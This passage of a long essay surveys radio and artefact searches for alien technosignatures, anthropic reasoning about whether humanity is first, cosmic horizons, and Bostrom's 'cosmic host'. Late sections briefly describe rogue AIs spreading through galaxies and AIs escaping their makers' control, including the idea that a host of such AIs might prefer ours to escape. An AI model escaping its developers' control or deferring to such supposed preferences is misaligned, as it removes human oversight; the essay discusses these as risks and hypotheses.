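Wright and colleagues calculated how much of the search for alien radio signals astronomers had completed by 2018. They described a "cosmic haystack" with eight dimensions: three for the transmitter's position, and one each for the signal's frequency, its bandwidth, how often it repeats, its polarisation and the sensitivity needed to detect it. The haystack extends about 33,000 light-years from Earth and includes transmitters that appear at least as powerful as the Arecibo telescope's planetary radar. The large surveys they counted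 had together covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of it, which is like searching about 8,000 litres of the Earth's oceans, or a small swimming pool.

A well-known 2010 estimate compared the searching done so far to examining one glass of water from the oceans. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) gives the range behind that estimate as 0.07 millilitres to 2,100 litres, depending on whether a transmitter lasts 100 years or 3 billion.

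These fractions depend heavily on where the haystack ends. Its volume grows as the fifth power of the maximum distance, so a haystack that extended only a tenth as far would be 100,000 times smaller. A small fraction also doesn't mean the chance of success was equally small, because one civilisation might send out many signals. Still, Wright and colleagues calculate that one survey of 692 stars could have found nothing even if megawatt transmitters were spread through space less than a light-year apart, broadcasting continuously in all directions.

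The limits are tighter for nearby stars and powerful beams. *A Novel Technosignature Search in the Breakthrough Listen Green Bank Telescope Archive* (2024) finds that fewer than 1% of stars within about 160 light-years have a continuous narrowband transmitter above 2 to 3 trillion watts in the frequencies it searched. These figures assume that the transmitter broadcasts equally in all directions. One that aimed a beam at Earth could be detected at far lower power. Arecibo's radar used about a million watts, but within its beam the signal was as strong as if it were broadcasting about 10 trillion watts in all directions.

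Other searches observe entire galaxies, so astronomers can check billions of stars at once, but they can detect only extremely powerful transmitters. Choza, Bautista and colleagues (2023), in *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life*, observed the centres of 97 nearby galaxies with the 100-metre Green Bank Telescope. They pointed it at each galaxy for five minutes, then away from it for five, and repeated this three times. A real signal should appear only when the telescope points at the galaxy, whereas interference from Earth often appears whether or not it does. The software recorded about 6 million possible signals, and 1,519 groups of them passed the first tests, but none turned out to be a transmission from another civilisation.

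To be detected at those distances, a transmitter had to appear to radiate about 10²⁶ watts, a sizeable fraction of the Sun's output. Choza and colleagues calculate that a civilisation 33 million light-years away could achieve this with about 10²⁰ watts if it aimed only at the inner part of the Milky Way. That is still millions of times the power humanity uses, and the transmitter would need radiators with several times the surface area of Jupiter to stay cool.

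In *Upper limits on transmitter rate of extragalactic civilizations placed by Breakthrough Listen*, Uno, Hashimoto and Goto (2023) used more distant galaxies, some over 3 billion light-years away, that happened to lie behind the target stars of earlier searches. They conclude that fewer than one in hundreds of trillions of civilisations has a transmitter above 7.7 × 10²⁶ watts. But they assume one civilisation for every star as massive as the Sun, so this is a limit per star, and it would be just as low if all those galaxies were lifeless. In *An Extragalactic Widefield Search for Technosignatures with the Murchison Widefield Array*, Tremblay and Tingay (2024) similarly set power limits for over 1,300 galaxies in a single field of view.

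These results rule out little more than intelligence explosions whose very powerful transmitters happened to be sending in our direction at the right time. The lack of detected signals so far also adds very little to Hart's argument, which never depended on it.

*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) describes a galaxy with civilisations that all these searches could have missed. Corbet supposes that technology levels off not far above our own, so nobody builds Dyson spheres or keeps a powerful beacon running for millions of years. A technological singularity might never happen, or might change the virtual world far more than the physical one. In the second case, many civilisations could have had an intelligence explosion and still be no easier to detect than the Earth.

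Corbet suggests, on admittedly arbitrary grounds, that the galaxy might have about 100,000 civilisations, or one per million stars. The Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect a planet up to about 650 light-years away if it gives off as much radio noise as the Earth. Roughly 3 million stars lie within that distance, so we would expect about three civilisations in range if Corbet's figure is right. Finding none would be only mild evidence against that figure, because a civilisation may give off such noise for only a short part of its history.

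### Looking for machines nearby

A probe that crossed the galaxy and then went quiet would be practically invisible from another star, but people might find one in the Solar System. Wright and colleagues question Hart's assumption that visitors would have settled the Earth permanently. They point out that people can travel between any two places on Earth within days, yet most places show no obvious sign of us. The claim that there are no alien machines anywhere in the Solar System is quite uncertain, because hardly anyone has looked.

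Crawford argues that a search for artefacts can cover far more time than a radio search. A radio search succeeds only if a signal passes the Earth while astronomers are listening, but an object on an undisturbed surface could have been there for billions of years. If one civilisation arose in the galaxy each year and each lasted 1,000 years, only 1,000 would exist now, but about 10 billion would have existed over the galaxy's history, any of which might have left an artefact here.

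Other civilisations might have left traces on the Moon without visiting it. Crawford develops a suggestion by Alexey Arkhipov that any civilisation active in space produces debris, as people have done since the 1950s. Starlight would push the smallest fragments out of their home system, and some would eventually settle on the Moon. Specks of unusual alloy about a thousandth of a millimetre across, buried in lunar soil, could reveal civilisations that never sent a probe and had tried to hide. Finding such a speck and showing that it is artificial would be very hard, but this is one of the few proposed tests that could detect a quiet civilisation on the other side of the galaxy.

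Self-replicating probes should leave more specific traces, because they have to mine and manufacture. Asteroids are an obvious source of metal, but Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, concludes that the remains of mined asteroids would be difficult to distinguish from the results of natural processes. The Moon would make a better factory site, and it has the materials for a simple nuclear reactor, similar to the Magnox reactors that Britain began building in the 1950s.

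A probe's nuclear reactor would leave chemical evidence that outlasted its machinery. Splitting uranium produces lighter elements, including forms of neodymium and barium, so the ground at an old reactor site should have unusual ratios of thorium to these elements. Geologists could look for such ratios in lunar samples without knowing the probe's purpose.

Ellery also suggests that a probe might leave a gift in exchange for the resources it had used, buried on the Moon where only a civilisation with advanced enough technology could find it. The most obvious gift would be a universal constructor, a machine that can build almost anything, including a copy of itself. This is much more speculative than the reactor test, because it assumes the probe's makers have a sense of fair trade, which even humans don't always share.

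Artefact searches could test for the small, cold and silent intelligence explosions that telescopes miss, if something from them reached the Solar System. A thorough survey of the Moon that found no odd isotope ratios would be evidence against probes having built reactors there. It would not be evidence against a probe that ran on sunlight, or one that stopped at an asteroid and never came near the Moon.

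## What does our own existence tell us about whether we are first?

If machines from an earlier intelligence explosion had taken over the Milky Way, people would probably never have evolved. Our existence might therefore suggest that no such explosion happened, and that ours would be the first. How far it supports that conclusion depends partly on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, which is disputed.

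### Everyone finds an empty galaxy

An insurer who phones houses to ask whether they have burned down will reach only the ones still standing. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some cases cannot appear in the evidence. If expanding machines leave no room for new observers, every civilisation like ours is in a galaxy that no expansion has reached, however common expansions are elsewhere.

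Suppose expansions have filled 99.9% of all galaxies. A galaxy picked at random then has a one in a thousand chance of being empty. But at the density Kipping uses, the observable universe would still contain about 130 million empty galaxies, and any new civilisation must arise in one of them. Its astronomers will always find their own galaxy untouched, just as they would if nobody had ever expanded. The earlier limit of one expansion per 230,000 galaxies assumes the Milky Way is a random galaxy, so it may be too strict.

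A civilisation in an untouched galaxy can still see expansions approaching, so the selection effect does not extend to the rest of the sky. The empty sky therefore remains good evidence against slow, conspicuous expansions, even for someone who thinks our existence is no evidence.

### First in, last out

Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, uses the selection effect to argue that we are first. The argument applies to anything that grows and reproduces, whether a biological species or a rogue AI. Berezin supposes that the first life to reach the stars always destroys its competitors, though not necessarily on purpose, much as a construction crew flattens an anthill. Even if most members of a civilisation were careful, one rogue AI could fill a supercluster of galaxies with copies of itself. Since we are still here, Berezin concludes that we were the first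 to arrive and "most likely, will be the last to leave". Our descendants or their machines would then destroy the competitors. Berezin considers this worse than extinction and hopes the conclusion is wrong.

The anthropic principle, that observers can find themselves only where observers can exist, explains why we are somewhere no expansion has reached, but not why we are first. Berezin relies on it alone to explain why we are first, and sees it as an advantage that the argument needs no rare Earth or Great Filter. But by Berezin's own figures, an expansion needs at least 500 million years to cross a supercluster, and civilisations farther away can start expanding in the meantime. If expansions at a tenth of light speed have filled half of the observable universe, more than 100,000 civilisations have started one, each in a galaxy that no other expansion had reached. If they had all reasoned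 as Berezin does, all but one would have wrongly concluded that they were first.

*Persistence solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. A "persistent" site is one that a spreading process has not yet reached. If we live at such a site, the stars around us are probably uninhabited too, because any civilisation that arose nearby would have had time to reach us. The rest of the galaxy could still be widely inhabited. The paper compares our region to Amazonia and calls the belief that we are the galaxy's first technological civilisation wishful thinking.

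Berezin also sets aside civilisations that stay at home, as irrelevant to the Fermi paradox. They matter here, because an intelligence explosion whose machines never left their planet would not have kept us from evolving. The argument therefore shows only that, if every explosion leads to an expansion that excludes later observers, none happened early enough and close enough for its front to have reached us. At 99% of light speed, fronts could have reached us from about 97% of the places and times that light could have, so we would very nearly be first in our past light cone. At a tenth of light speed the figure is 0.1%, so earlier explosions could have happened almost anywhere in our past light cone.

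### Two rules and two universes

Philosophers have two main rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as all civilisations at our stage. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence favours each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers like us that it implies.

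Suppose there are only two ways the universe could be, and we initially think them equally likely. For simplicity, we count each civilisation as one observer.

| | Sparse universe | Busy universe |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations at our stage | 1 | 100 |
| Those that see an empty sky | 1 | 10 |
| Share that see an empty sky | 100% | 10% |

We see an empty sky. Under SSA, we compare the shares in the last row, which favour the sparse universe by ten to one, so the probability of the busy universe falls from 50% to 9%. Under SIA, we compare the numbers in the row above, which favour the busy universe by ten to one, so its probability rises to 91%. If we ask only whether at least one civilisation would see what we see, the answer is yes in both universes, and the probability stays at 50%. SSA also gives 50% if the reference class contains only civilisations with an empty sky.

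Both rules have consequences that many people find hard to accept. If two physical theories had equal support but one implied a trillion times as many observers, a follower of SIA would be almost certain of that one before anyone ran an experiment. Olson's *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* describes a version in which this "presumptuous philosopher" keeps betting that life is plentiful, and goes into debt, as experimental evidence against it accumulates.

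SSA leads to the Doomsday argument. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If 200 billion people will ever live, that is half of them, but if 200 trillion will, it is only one in 2,000. Being born this early is a thousand times more likely in the first case, so SSA multiplies the odds of the shorter future by a thousand. SIA cancels this exactly, because the longer future has a thousand times as many people. SSA also requires a reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

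### Is the filter ahead of us?

Katja Grace argued in 2010 that SIA implies the Great Filter is ahead of us. Suppose that with an early filter, one planet in a billion reaches our stage, and every civilisation that reaches it goes on to expand. With a late filter, one planet in a thousand reaches our stage, and one in a million of those civilisations expands. Either way, one planet in a billion produces an expanding civilisation, so the two filters explain the silence equally well. But the late filter implies a million times as many civilisations like ours. If the two filters started out equally likely, SIA makes the late one a million times as likely as the early one, and our chance of expanding falls from about 50% to two in a million.

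More generally, let *a* be the share of planets that reach our stage and *q* the chance that a civilisation at our stage expands. The silence limits the product *aq*, so if *q* is ten times smaller, *a* can be ten times larger. SIA favours large *a*, which in effect divides the starting probability of each value of *q* by *q*. Cook (2022) obtained this result in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, and notes that Olson and Ord (2021) had also found it in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*. If we start with *q* spread evenly on a log scale from 1% to 100%, SIA raises the probability that *q* is below 10% from 50% to 91% and lowers the average *q* from 21% to about 5%.

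The argument makes it more likely that civilisations at our stage never have an intelligence explosion, or that they have one but its machines don't spread into space. A long history of such quiet explosions is therefore a serious possibility under SIA. The argument gives no reason to fear an AI that kills its makers and spreads, because that would count as an expansion.

*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* reaches a similar conclusion from biology. If life can travel between stars, for instance inside rocks, a single origin could seed billions of planets, and a universe where this happens might have a billion times as many civilisations. Under SIA, we probably live in such a universe, even if life hardly ever begins from scratch. Our galaxy should then have many planets with life, and the filter may well come later.

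The argument depends on SIA. Without it, the silence is no special reason for pessimism, as *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* concluded. Even with SIA, the argument can fail. Cook considers the possibility that expanding civilisations run simulations of people like us. If each runs a fixed number, then the number of observers like us is proportional to the product of *q* and *a*. The silence fixes that product, so SIA no longer favours a small *q*. In that case, however, we are probably in a simulation ourselves.

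### How full should we expect the universe to be?

The same trade-off can be applied to the whole universe. In Kipping's model, the average number of expansions that should have reached a galaxy by now (*X* in the earlier formula) is proportional to the spawn rate *λ*. We can write it as *kλ*, where *k* depends on how fast the fronts move and how long they have had. The share of galaxies still empty is *e*^(−*kλ*). If civilisations like ours also arise at a rate proportional to *λ*, the number of them around today is

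*N* ∝ *λe*^(−*kλ*)

A higher *λ* produces more civilisations but leaves fewer galaxies for them to arise in. The number is greatest where the derivative is zero:

d*N*/d*λ* ∝ (1 − *kλ*)*e*^(−*kλ*) = 0

This gives *kλ* = 1, so the filled share is 1 − *e*⁻¹, or about 63%. If the fronts move at a tenth of light speed, that is about one origin per 700,000 galaxies.

| *kλ* | Share of galaxies full | Observers like us, compared with the maximum |
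|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 41% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.1% |

Kipping warns that this weighting is a heuristic. It takes today's date as given, whereas a fuller version of SIA would count observers at all times, including the far future, when star formation will have dwindled and most stars will have died. The model leaves out both changes. It also assumes that civilisations like ours become more common in proportion to expansions, which need not be true if civilisations differ in how often they expand.

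Kipping nevertheless thinks that SIA gives some support to the existence of expansions. If nothing stopped observers from arising, SIA would lead us to expect a crowded universe, which we don't see. Something must be limiting the number of observers, and expansion would do that, although Kipping accepts that other mechanisms might as well. Predictions of this kind have a respectable precedent. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg used the requirement that observers exist to predict the approximate size of the cosmological constant, which governs the accelerating expansion of space, before astronomers measured it.

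Turning the table's weights into probabilities requires a starting opinion about *λ*. Olson gave every power of ten the same probability, which means weighting each rate by 1/*λ*. This cancels the *λ* in front of Kipping's formula and leaves *e*^(−*kλ*), so every filled share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The average is 50%, and there is a 1% chance that less than 1% of the universe is full and the same chance that more than 99% is. Kipping and Lewis also gave every power of ten the same weight, but they found the middle unlikely. Here SIA makes the extremes less likely, because very few civilisations like ours exist in either.

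Olson's main result is that the chance of at least one expansion being visible from Earth is 1 − *v*³, where *v* is the speed of the expansion fronts as a fraction of the speed of light. The expected number of visible expansions is 1/*v*³ − 1.

| Speed of the fronts | Chance that at least one is visible | Expected number visible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 7 |
| 80% | 49% | 1 |
| 99% | 3% | 0.03 |

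No survey has yet searched the whole sky for expansions at such distances. If one did and found nothing, someone who accepts SIA should mainly conclude that expansions are fast. If expansion fronts move at half the speed of light, that person should still expect expanding civilisations to eventually fill about 95% of the universe.

These answers hardly depend on how the universe is expanding, when life became possible, or how wide a range of rates one starts with. However wide the range, SIA narrows it to about three powers of ten. Olson thinks this might be a reason for suspicion, since it is a lot to learn just from the fact that we exist, and calls the use of SIA the "weakest link" in the argument.

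### Five per cent of the reachable universe

Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, made a similar calculation from the bottom up for *f*, the fraction of Earth-like planets that produce a civilisation able and willing to travel between galaxies. Finnveden built *f* from how often life begins, how often it becomes intelligent, and how often intelligent civilisations send out probes. The assumptions about how often life begins were deliberately pessimistic. The middle estimate was one planet in 10¹⁰⁰, with an uncertainty of 50 powers of ten either way, which leaves about a 5% chance that life begins on more than one planet in 10²⁰.

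Next, Finnveden estimated that probes travelling at 80% of light speed could have reached us from 1.74 × 10¹⁶ planets. The chance that none of these planets sent any is (1 − *f*) raised to that power, which is so small for *f* much above 10⁻¹⁵ that such values are ruled out. Finally, Finnveden weighted each possibility by how often it would produce a civilisation like ours, as SIA requires. This completely overrode the pessimistic assumptions about life, and the median estimate of *f* was 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷.

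The most likely value, 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, is almost exactly one divided by the number of planets. This is the same result as Kipping's *kλ* = 1, with planets in place of galaxies. The agreement shows the arithmetic is sound, but it isn't independent evidence, because both calculations use SIA.

Finnveden then simulated expansions until about 60 billion years after the Big Bang. With *f* at its median, probes from Earth are the first to reach only 0.5% of the space accessible to them. Averaged over all values of *f*, they are the first to reach 5%. If Earth had sent no probes, others would eventually have taken 64% of that 5%, and the remaining 36% would have stayed empty. An intelligence explosion on Earth would then be one of a great many, and others would already have claimed most of the space its machines could reach.

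Finnveden prefers anthropic decision theory, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2011. In the example of the two universes, someone who follows it still gives the busy universe a probability of 50%. But they also consider that in the busy universe, ten civilisations in our position are making the same choice. If they care about total welfare, a decision there matters ten times as much, so they act as if the busy universe had a probability of 91%. They make the same choices as a follower of SIA while still believing that the two universes are equally likely.

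### The same model under different rules

Cook compared the rules in a single model with eight uncertain quantities, including the number of hard steps, how long planets can stay habitable, how fast expansions move and what fraction of civilisations start one. The model compares simulated worlds with what we know: the age of the universe, the age of the Earth, the billion or so years it should remain habitable, and the absence of any visible expansion in the sky.

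Out of a million simulated worlds, the one that fits best has five hard steps, each with an average waiting time of 75 billion years, and no habitable planets around small red stars. About 7,000 expanding civilisations appear in each volume the size of the observable universe. They expand at 80% of light speed, already hold about 22% of that volume, and are visible from about 35% of it. Only 2.5% of civilisations at our stage ever expand. People on Earth would typically wait 1.5 billion years to see an expanding civilisation, and the chance of one coming into view in the next century is about one in 20 million. These figures describe one simulated world, not an average over all the plausible ones.

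This world fits best under both SSA and SIA. But before considering any evidence, Cook gives a lot of probability to worlds where life is so rare that we are alone. SSA does not penalize those worlds, while SIA reduces their probability to almost zero. Cook tried three sets of starting assumptions about how easily life arises, and the table gives the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

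| Rule | Life fairly easy | Balanced | Life hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, counting civilisations at our stage | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, counting all observers, including those in expanding civilisations | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| Anthropic decision theory, for someone who values total welfare | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Anthropic decision theory, for someone who values average welfare | 70% | 89% | 94% |

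(The last two rows show how much weight to give the possibility when making decisions, not how strongly to believe it.)

The choice of rule matters far more than the assumptions about biology. Assuming that life arises fairly easily, rather than with difficulty, lowers the figure under SSA from 92% to 64%, while changing the rule lowers it to almost nothing.

Under SSA, the answer also depends on whether planets around small red stars can support advanced life. If they can, SSA gives more support to expanding civilisations, because the deadline those civilisations set would explain why we are so early. When Cook spread the starting probabilities evenly on a logarithmic scale and assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the probability that we are alone fell to 59%.

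SSA can be presumptuous too. In another test, Cook started with only a 0.3% chance that no planet stays habitable for longer than 10 billion years. Applying SSA raised this to 55%, only because it would make us more typical. Astronomers might reasonably object to using this argument to decide whether planets around most of the galaxy's stars are habitable.

Cook's SSA results contradict Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly used the same rule and concluded that expanding civilisations are out there. Cook thinks they switched reference classes, comparing us with civilisations on planets that last about as long as the Earth when they estimated the number of hard steps, but with civilisations on all planets when they argued that we are early. If they had kept to the first group, we would not look especially early. If they had kept to the second, our early date would have been evidence for fewer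 hard steps. Either way, there would be less need for a deadline to explain why we are early.

### Reasoning without a rule

A reader who accepts neither SSA nor SIA can still reject hypotheses under which probably nobody like us would exist anywhere. This is a fairly strong requirement. If fronts move at a tenth of light speed, one origin per 27,000 galaxies would leave only one galaxy in the observable universe untouched. Treating the Milky Way as a random galaxy gave a limit of one origin per 230,000 galaxies, so allowing fully for the selection effect loosens the limit less than tenfold.

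The limit is so tight because the number of empty galaxies falls exponentially as expansions become more common. Even if the whole universe were 10¹⁰⁰ times as large as the part we can observe, it would have only one empty galaxy left at one origin per 2,700. The limit disappears only in an infinite universe, where some galaxies would stay empty however common expansions were.

We don't need a rule to use the evidence from the sky either, because our existence doesn't guarantee that other galaxies look natural. *Too Early?* concludes from the Fermi paradox that any theory of life in the universe must allow for a large region that intelligent life doesn't currently fill. That is compatible with our being alone, and with thousands of expansions whose light hasn't reached us yet. It is also compatible with any number of earlier intelligence explosions whose machines stayed at home, since those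 would have left our galaxy and our sky as we find them.

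## Could there be others that we can never observe?

We could have missed an earlier intelligence explosion because its machines never spread beyond the place where they were built. It could also have happened so far away that its light will never reach us, whatever its machines did.

### How far we can see and reach

Space has been expanding for 13.8 billion years, so the places whose oldest light is reaching us now are much more than 13.8 billion light-years away. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates several limits of this kind, assuming that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. All distances are to where things are today.

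| Region | Radius (billion light-years) | Volume compared with the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Places we could reach and return from at light speed | 8.2 | 0.6% |
| Places that anything leaving Earth today could ever reach | 16.5 | 4.5% |
| Places whose light could have reached us by now (the observable universe) | 46.4 | 100% |
| Places whose light will ever reach Earth | 62.9 | 2.5 times |
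| Places that travellers from Earth could ever see | 79.4 | 5 times |

Astronomers see most of the observable universe as it was billions of years ago. Ord's figures imply that the light now reaching us from about 15 billion light-years away left when the universe was 4.1 billion years old. In Kipping's model, the earliest expansions start about 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If that is right, we see everything beyond 15 billion light-years, which is 97% of the observable universe by volume, as it was before any intelligence explosion could have happened. Even a perfect telescope would find no explosions there, however many have happened since.

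Waiting longer doesn't help much. Light from an intelligence explosion that happens today will eventually reach Earth only if the explosion is within 16.5 billion light-years, which is also the farthest a signal sent from Earth today could reach. Any that happen today in the other 95% of the observable universe will never be visible from Earth.

### Why the separation is permanent

As space expands, light takes longer and longer to travel between galaxies that are a billion light-years apart today. Ord expects distances between groups of galaxies eventually to double every 12 billion years. If they already did, light leaving Earth now would take 12 billion years to reach a galaxy that is 8.7 billion light-years away today. In the next 12 billion years it would get only 4.3 billion light-years farther, measured by today's distances, then 2.2 billion, and so on. It would never reach a galaxy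 that is more than 17.3 billion light-years away today. Ord's full calculation, which includes the effect of matter on the expansion, puts this limit at 16.5 billion.

The limit shrinks by about a light-year every year. In roughly 150 billion years, nothing will be able to travel to any other group of galaxies from the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with ours.

This also limits what a first mover could control. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) treats the 16.5 billion light-years as a budget that every journey uses up. A ship that travels a distance *R* at a fraction *v* of light speed uses *R*/*v* of the budget, because light could have gone that far in the same time. A message home uses another *R*. A new colony can therefore signal home only if

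*R*/*v* + *R* < 16.5

Probes travelling at half the speed of light could eventually get 8.25 billion light-years from Earth, but colonies more than 5.5 billion light-years away could never send a message back. About 70% of the final territory would be too far away to send a message back, or about 87% if the probes travelled at 99% of light speed. A singleton on Earth could not supervise those colonies, so it would have to build its rules into the probes before they left.

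An intelligence explosion on Earth could not prevent others in the 95% of the observable universe that is out of reach. For it to remain the only one in the observable universe, none must ever occur in those regions.

This depends on the expansion continuing to accelerate, and cosmologists disagree about whether it will. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) reports that the first three years of data from DESI, a survey of almost 50 million galaxies, suggest that dark energy is weakening. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans is "very convinced" by the result, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted its data. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) adds data from a separate survey and finds evidence for changing dark energy at 3 standard deviations. A deviation that large would occur by chance about once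 in 370 tries.

A slight weakening of dark energy would leave Ord's picture roughly intact. In one model that *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) fits to the data, the expansion has a 94% probability of eventually reversing, and the universe then collapses. This figure depends on the model and its starting assumptions, and the universe does not collapse in the single best fit. If the expansion went on forever but stopped accelerating, light could reach any galaxy given enough time. Ord points out that a civilisation expanding through a large enough universe would then eventually meet others, however rare they were.

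### The only one here, and one of many

Suppose that intelligence explosions happen independently and equally often everywhere. Let *m* be the average number so far in a volume the size of the observable universe, and let the whole universe be *V* times that size. If one happens on Earth, the chance that there has been at least one other somewhere follows the same formula as the share of full galaxies in Kipping's model:

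1 − *e*^(−*mV*)

| Average number per observable universe (*m*) | Chance of another in the observable universe | Size of universe that makes another as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 7 observable universes |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 69 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 690,000 |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | practically zero | 7 × 10⁹⁹ |

In the second row, an explosion on Earth would almost certainly be the only one in the observable universe. But if the universe is 300 times as large as the part we can observe, there is a 95% chance that there has been another.

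Nobody knows how large the universe is. Nautilus' *Could the Universe Be Finite?* (2023) notes that if it ended exactly where our view does, we would be at its centre, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Space could instead curve back on itself, and *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* explains that if it did so on a small enough scale, we could already see everything there is, including our own galaxy at an earlier age. But *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites an estimate that the whole universe is, with 99% confidence, at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part. If *m* is 1 in 10, even a universe of that minimum size gives a 54% chance of another explosion.

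There is no known upper limit on the universe's size. *Exceeding Expectations* considers a starting opinion about finite universes in which the probability of a volume *V* is proportional to *V*^(−5/3). Combined with the minimum above, this gives only a 1% chance that the universe is more than 1,000 times the minimum size. Yet the average size is infinite, because the probabilities fall too slowly as size grows. The average number of other explosions is therefore infinite too, even if *m* is so small that there are probably none. As with the Drake equation, the average is a poor guide to how many there are likely to be.

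If the universe really is infinite and much the same everywhere, any value of *m* above zero gives infinitely many explosions.

### When "first" loses its meaning

Cosmologists can still put distant intelligence explosions in order by the time since the Big Bang. But the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) points out that this clock is chosen for convenience and that others are possible. The Solar System moves at about 0.12% of the speed of light relative to the general expansion. If we ignore the stretching of space and set our clocks by our own motion, the date of an event 10 billion light-years away can shift by about 12 million years. That could reverse the order of two explosions that far apart in space and 5 million years apart in cosmic time.

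Which of two intelligence explosions came first would make no practical difference if neither could ever affect the other. Two civilisations that start today more than 33 billion light-years apart can never both affect the same place.

In an infinite universe, there may be no first intelligence explosion. Suppose that explosions become possible at some date after the Big Bang, and that there is some chance of one in any period after that date, however short. Then for every explosion there is an earlier one somewhere else, just as there is no smallest number greater than zero. "First in our past light cone" still has a clear meaning, because that region is finite and all observers agree on what it contains.

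### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that civilisations we can never meet might matter to anyone building a superintelligence. The "cosmic host" is whatever beings have preferences that dominate at the largest scale. They could be civilisations spanning galaxies, superintelligent machines, or a god.

Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, because there are several independent ways it could:

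- The universe may be infinite, or large enough to contain many advanced civilisations.
- There may be other universes, as some theories of cosmic inflation and string theory suggest.
- We may be living in a computer simulation. If advanced civilisations run enough simulations of people like us, most such people are simulated, and whoever runs ours belongs to the host.

SIA would make a host even more likely. The case for a host doesn't depend on there being other civilisations nearby. Bostrom considers it "very far from certain", and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains any.

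If we are in a simulation, an intelligence explosion on Earth would probably not be the first in any important sense, since whoever runs the simulation must already have enormous computing power. The simulators would also be an exception to the rule about horizons, because they could affect us without being anywhere in our space.

The other members of the host could influence us only indirectly. Suppose a distant civilisation controls something we care about, such as how well the people in its region live. It predicts how civilisations like ours behave and treats those people better if it expects us to cooperate. If we know this, we have a reason to cooperate, even though no signal passes between us. Bostrom suggests that norms could emerge from many such relationships. We might also have moral reasons to follow these norms, much as a guest has reason to respect the rules of a house.

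Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a "good cosmic citizen", meaning it should be modest and cooperative, respect the host's norms and not insist that human values prevail everywhere. It would help if its goals were easy to satisfy. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, and an AI with similar preferences would find it easier to share.

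### How much weight can an untestable claim carry?

One critic has divided Bostrom's argument into five assumptions. Advanced minds must be rational in a sense we would recognise, able to coordinate across vast distances, and concerned about what happens far away. Their preferences must also give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover those preferences. If each assumption has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only about 17%. Cooperation without contact is especially fragile because each side must predict the other's reasoning, and minds with very different origins may reason too differently to do that.

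A more basic objection is that no observation could test the claim. *Causal structures in cosmology* (2016) concludes that we cannot test for other universes by observation unless one has collided with ours. The philosopher Manchak (2025) argues in *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It* that the universe would remain unknowable in one sense even if we had every possible observation from every place and time.

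*Numerical coincidences and 'tuning' in cosmology* defends talking about what we can't observe. Nobody thinks it's unscientific to talk about galaxies too faint for today's telescopes. If the expansion of the universe were slowing down, galaxies beyond our present horizon would come into view after billions of years, and it would be odd if the length of the wait made it unscientific to talk about them. Accelerating expansion means some galaxies will never come into view, but it seems just as odd to doubt that they exist because of how space will expand in the future.

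This is a good reason to believe in ordinary galaxies just past the horizon, since the universe looks much the same in every direction up to that point. It gives some support to believing in civilisations farther out, provided that *m* isn't too small, but almost none to any particular view of what they want. Some might reward restraint and others expansion, and without evidence about which is more common, the two possibilities could cancel out. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* also calls it unclear whether such distant observers should count as evidence under SIA, because for practical purposes they might as well live in a separate universe.

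Much of Bostrom's advice is easy to accept because people already have their own reasons to want a modest and cooperative AI. But it could conflict with human interests. Bostrom considers the possibility that AIs which escape their makers' intentions all end up with the same goal. If the host consists mostly of such AIs, it may prefer that ours escape too. Deferring to that preference would be a large concession to beings whose existence nobody can check.

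### Others who could reach us

Civilisations within reach could eventually overpower us. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, estimated an 80% chance that this would happen if humanity could never build superintelligence. Soares gave 50% to aliens that had evolved naturally and 30% to AI that had escaped its alien makers' control. In the remaining 20% of cases, we would keep control of our part of the universe. Soares called these numbers rough guesses, and also guessed that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light-years away.

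The estimated chance of being overpowered depends on whether an intelligence explosion here would be the only one within reach. Someone who thinks it 70% likely that nobody else will ever be able to reach us must put that chance at 30% or less. Civilisations beyond the horizon don't raise it, even if there are infinitely many.

Soares used the estimate to argue against giving up superintelligence forever, but he supported delaying it until people know how to make it safe. Such a delay would matter little on cosmic timescales. By Ord's figures, the region we could ever affect shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, so waiting a century would lose about one part in 50 million. Hanson and colleagues expect any meeting with another expanding civilisation to be at least 200 million years away.

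Bostrom worries that a pause could become permanent. If a developer with a year's lead stops for six months to check its safety measures, competitors will eventually catch up and end the pause. But a worldwide ban of the same length might create institutions and public attitudes that keep extending it.
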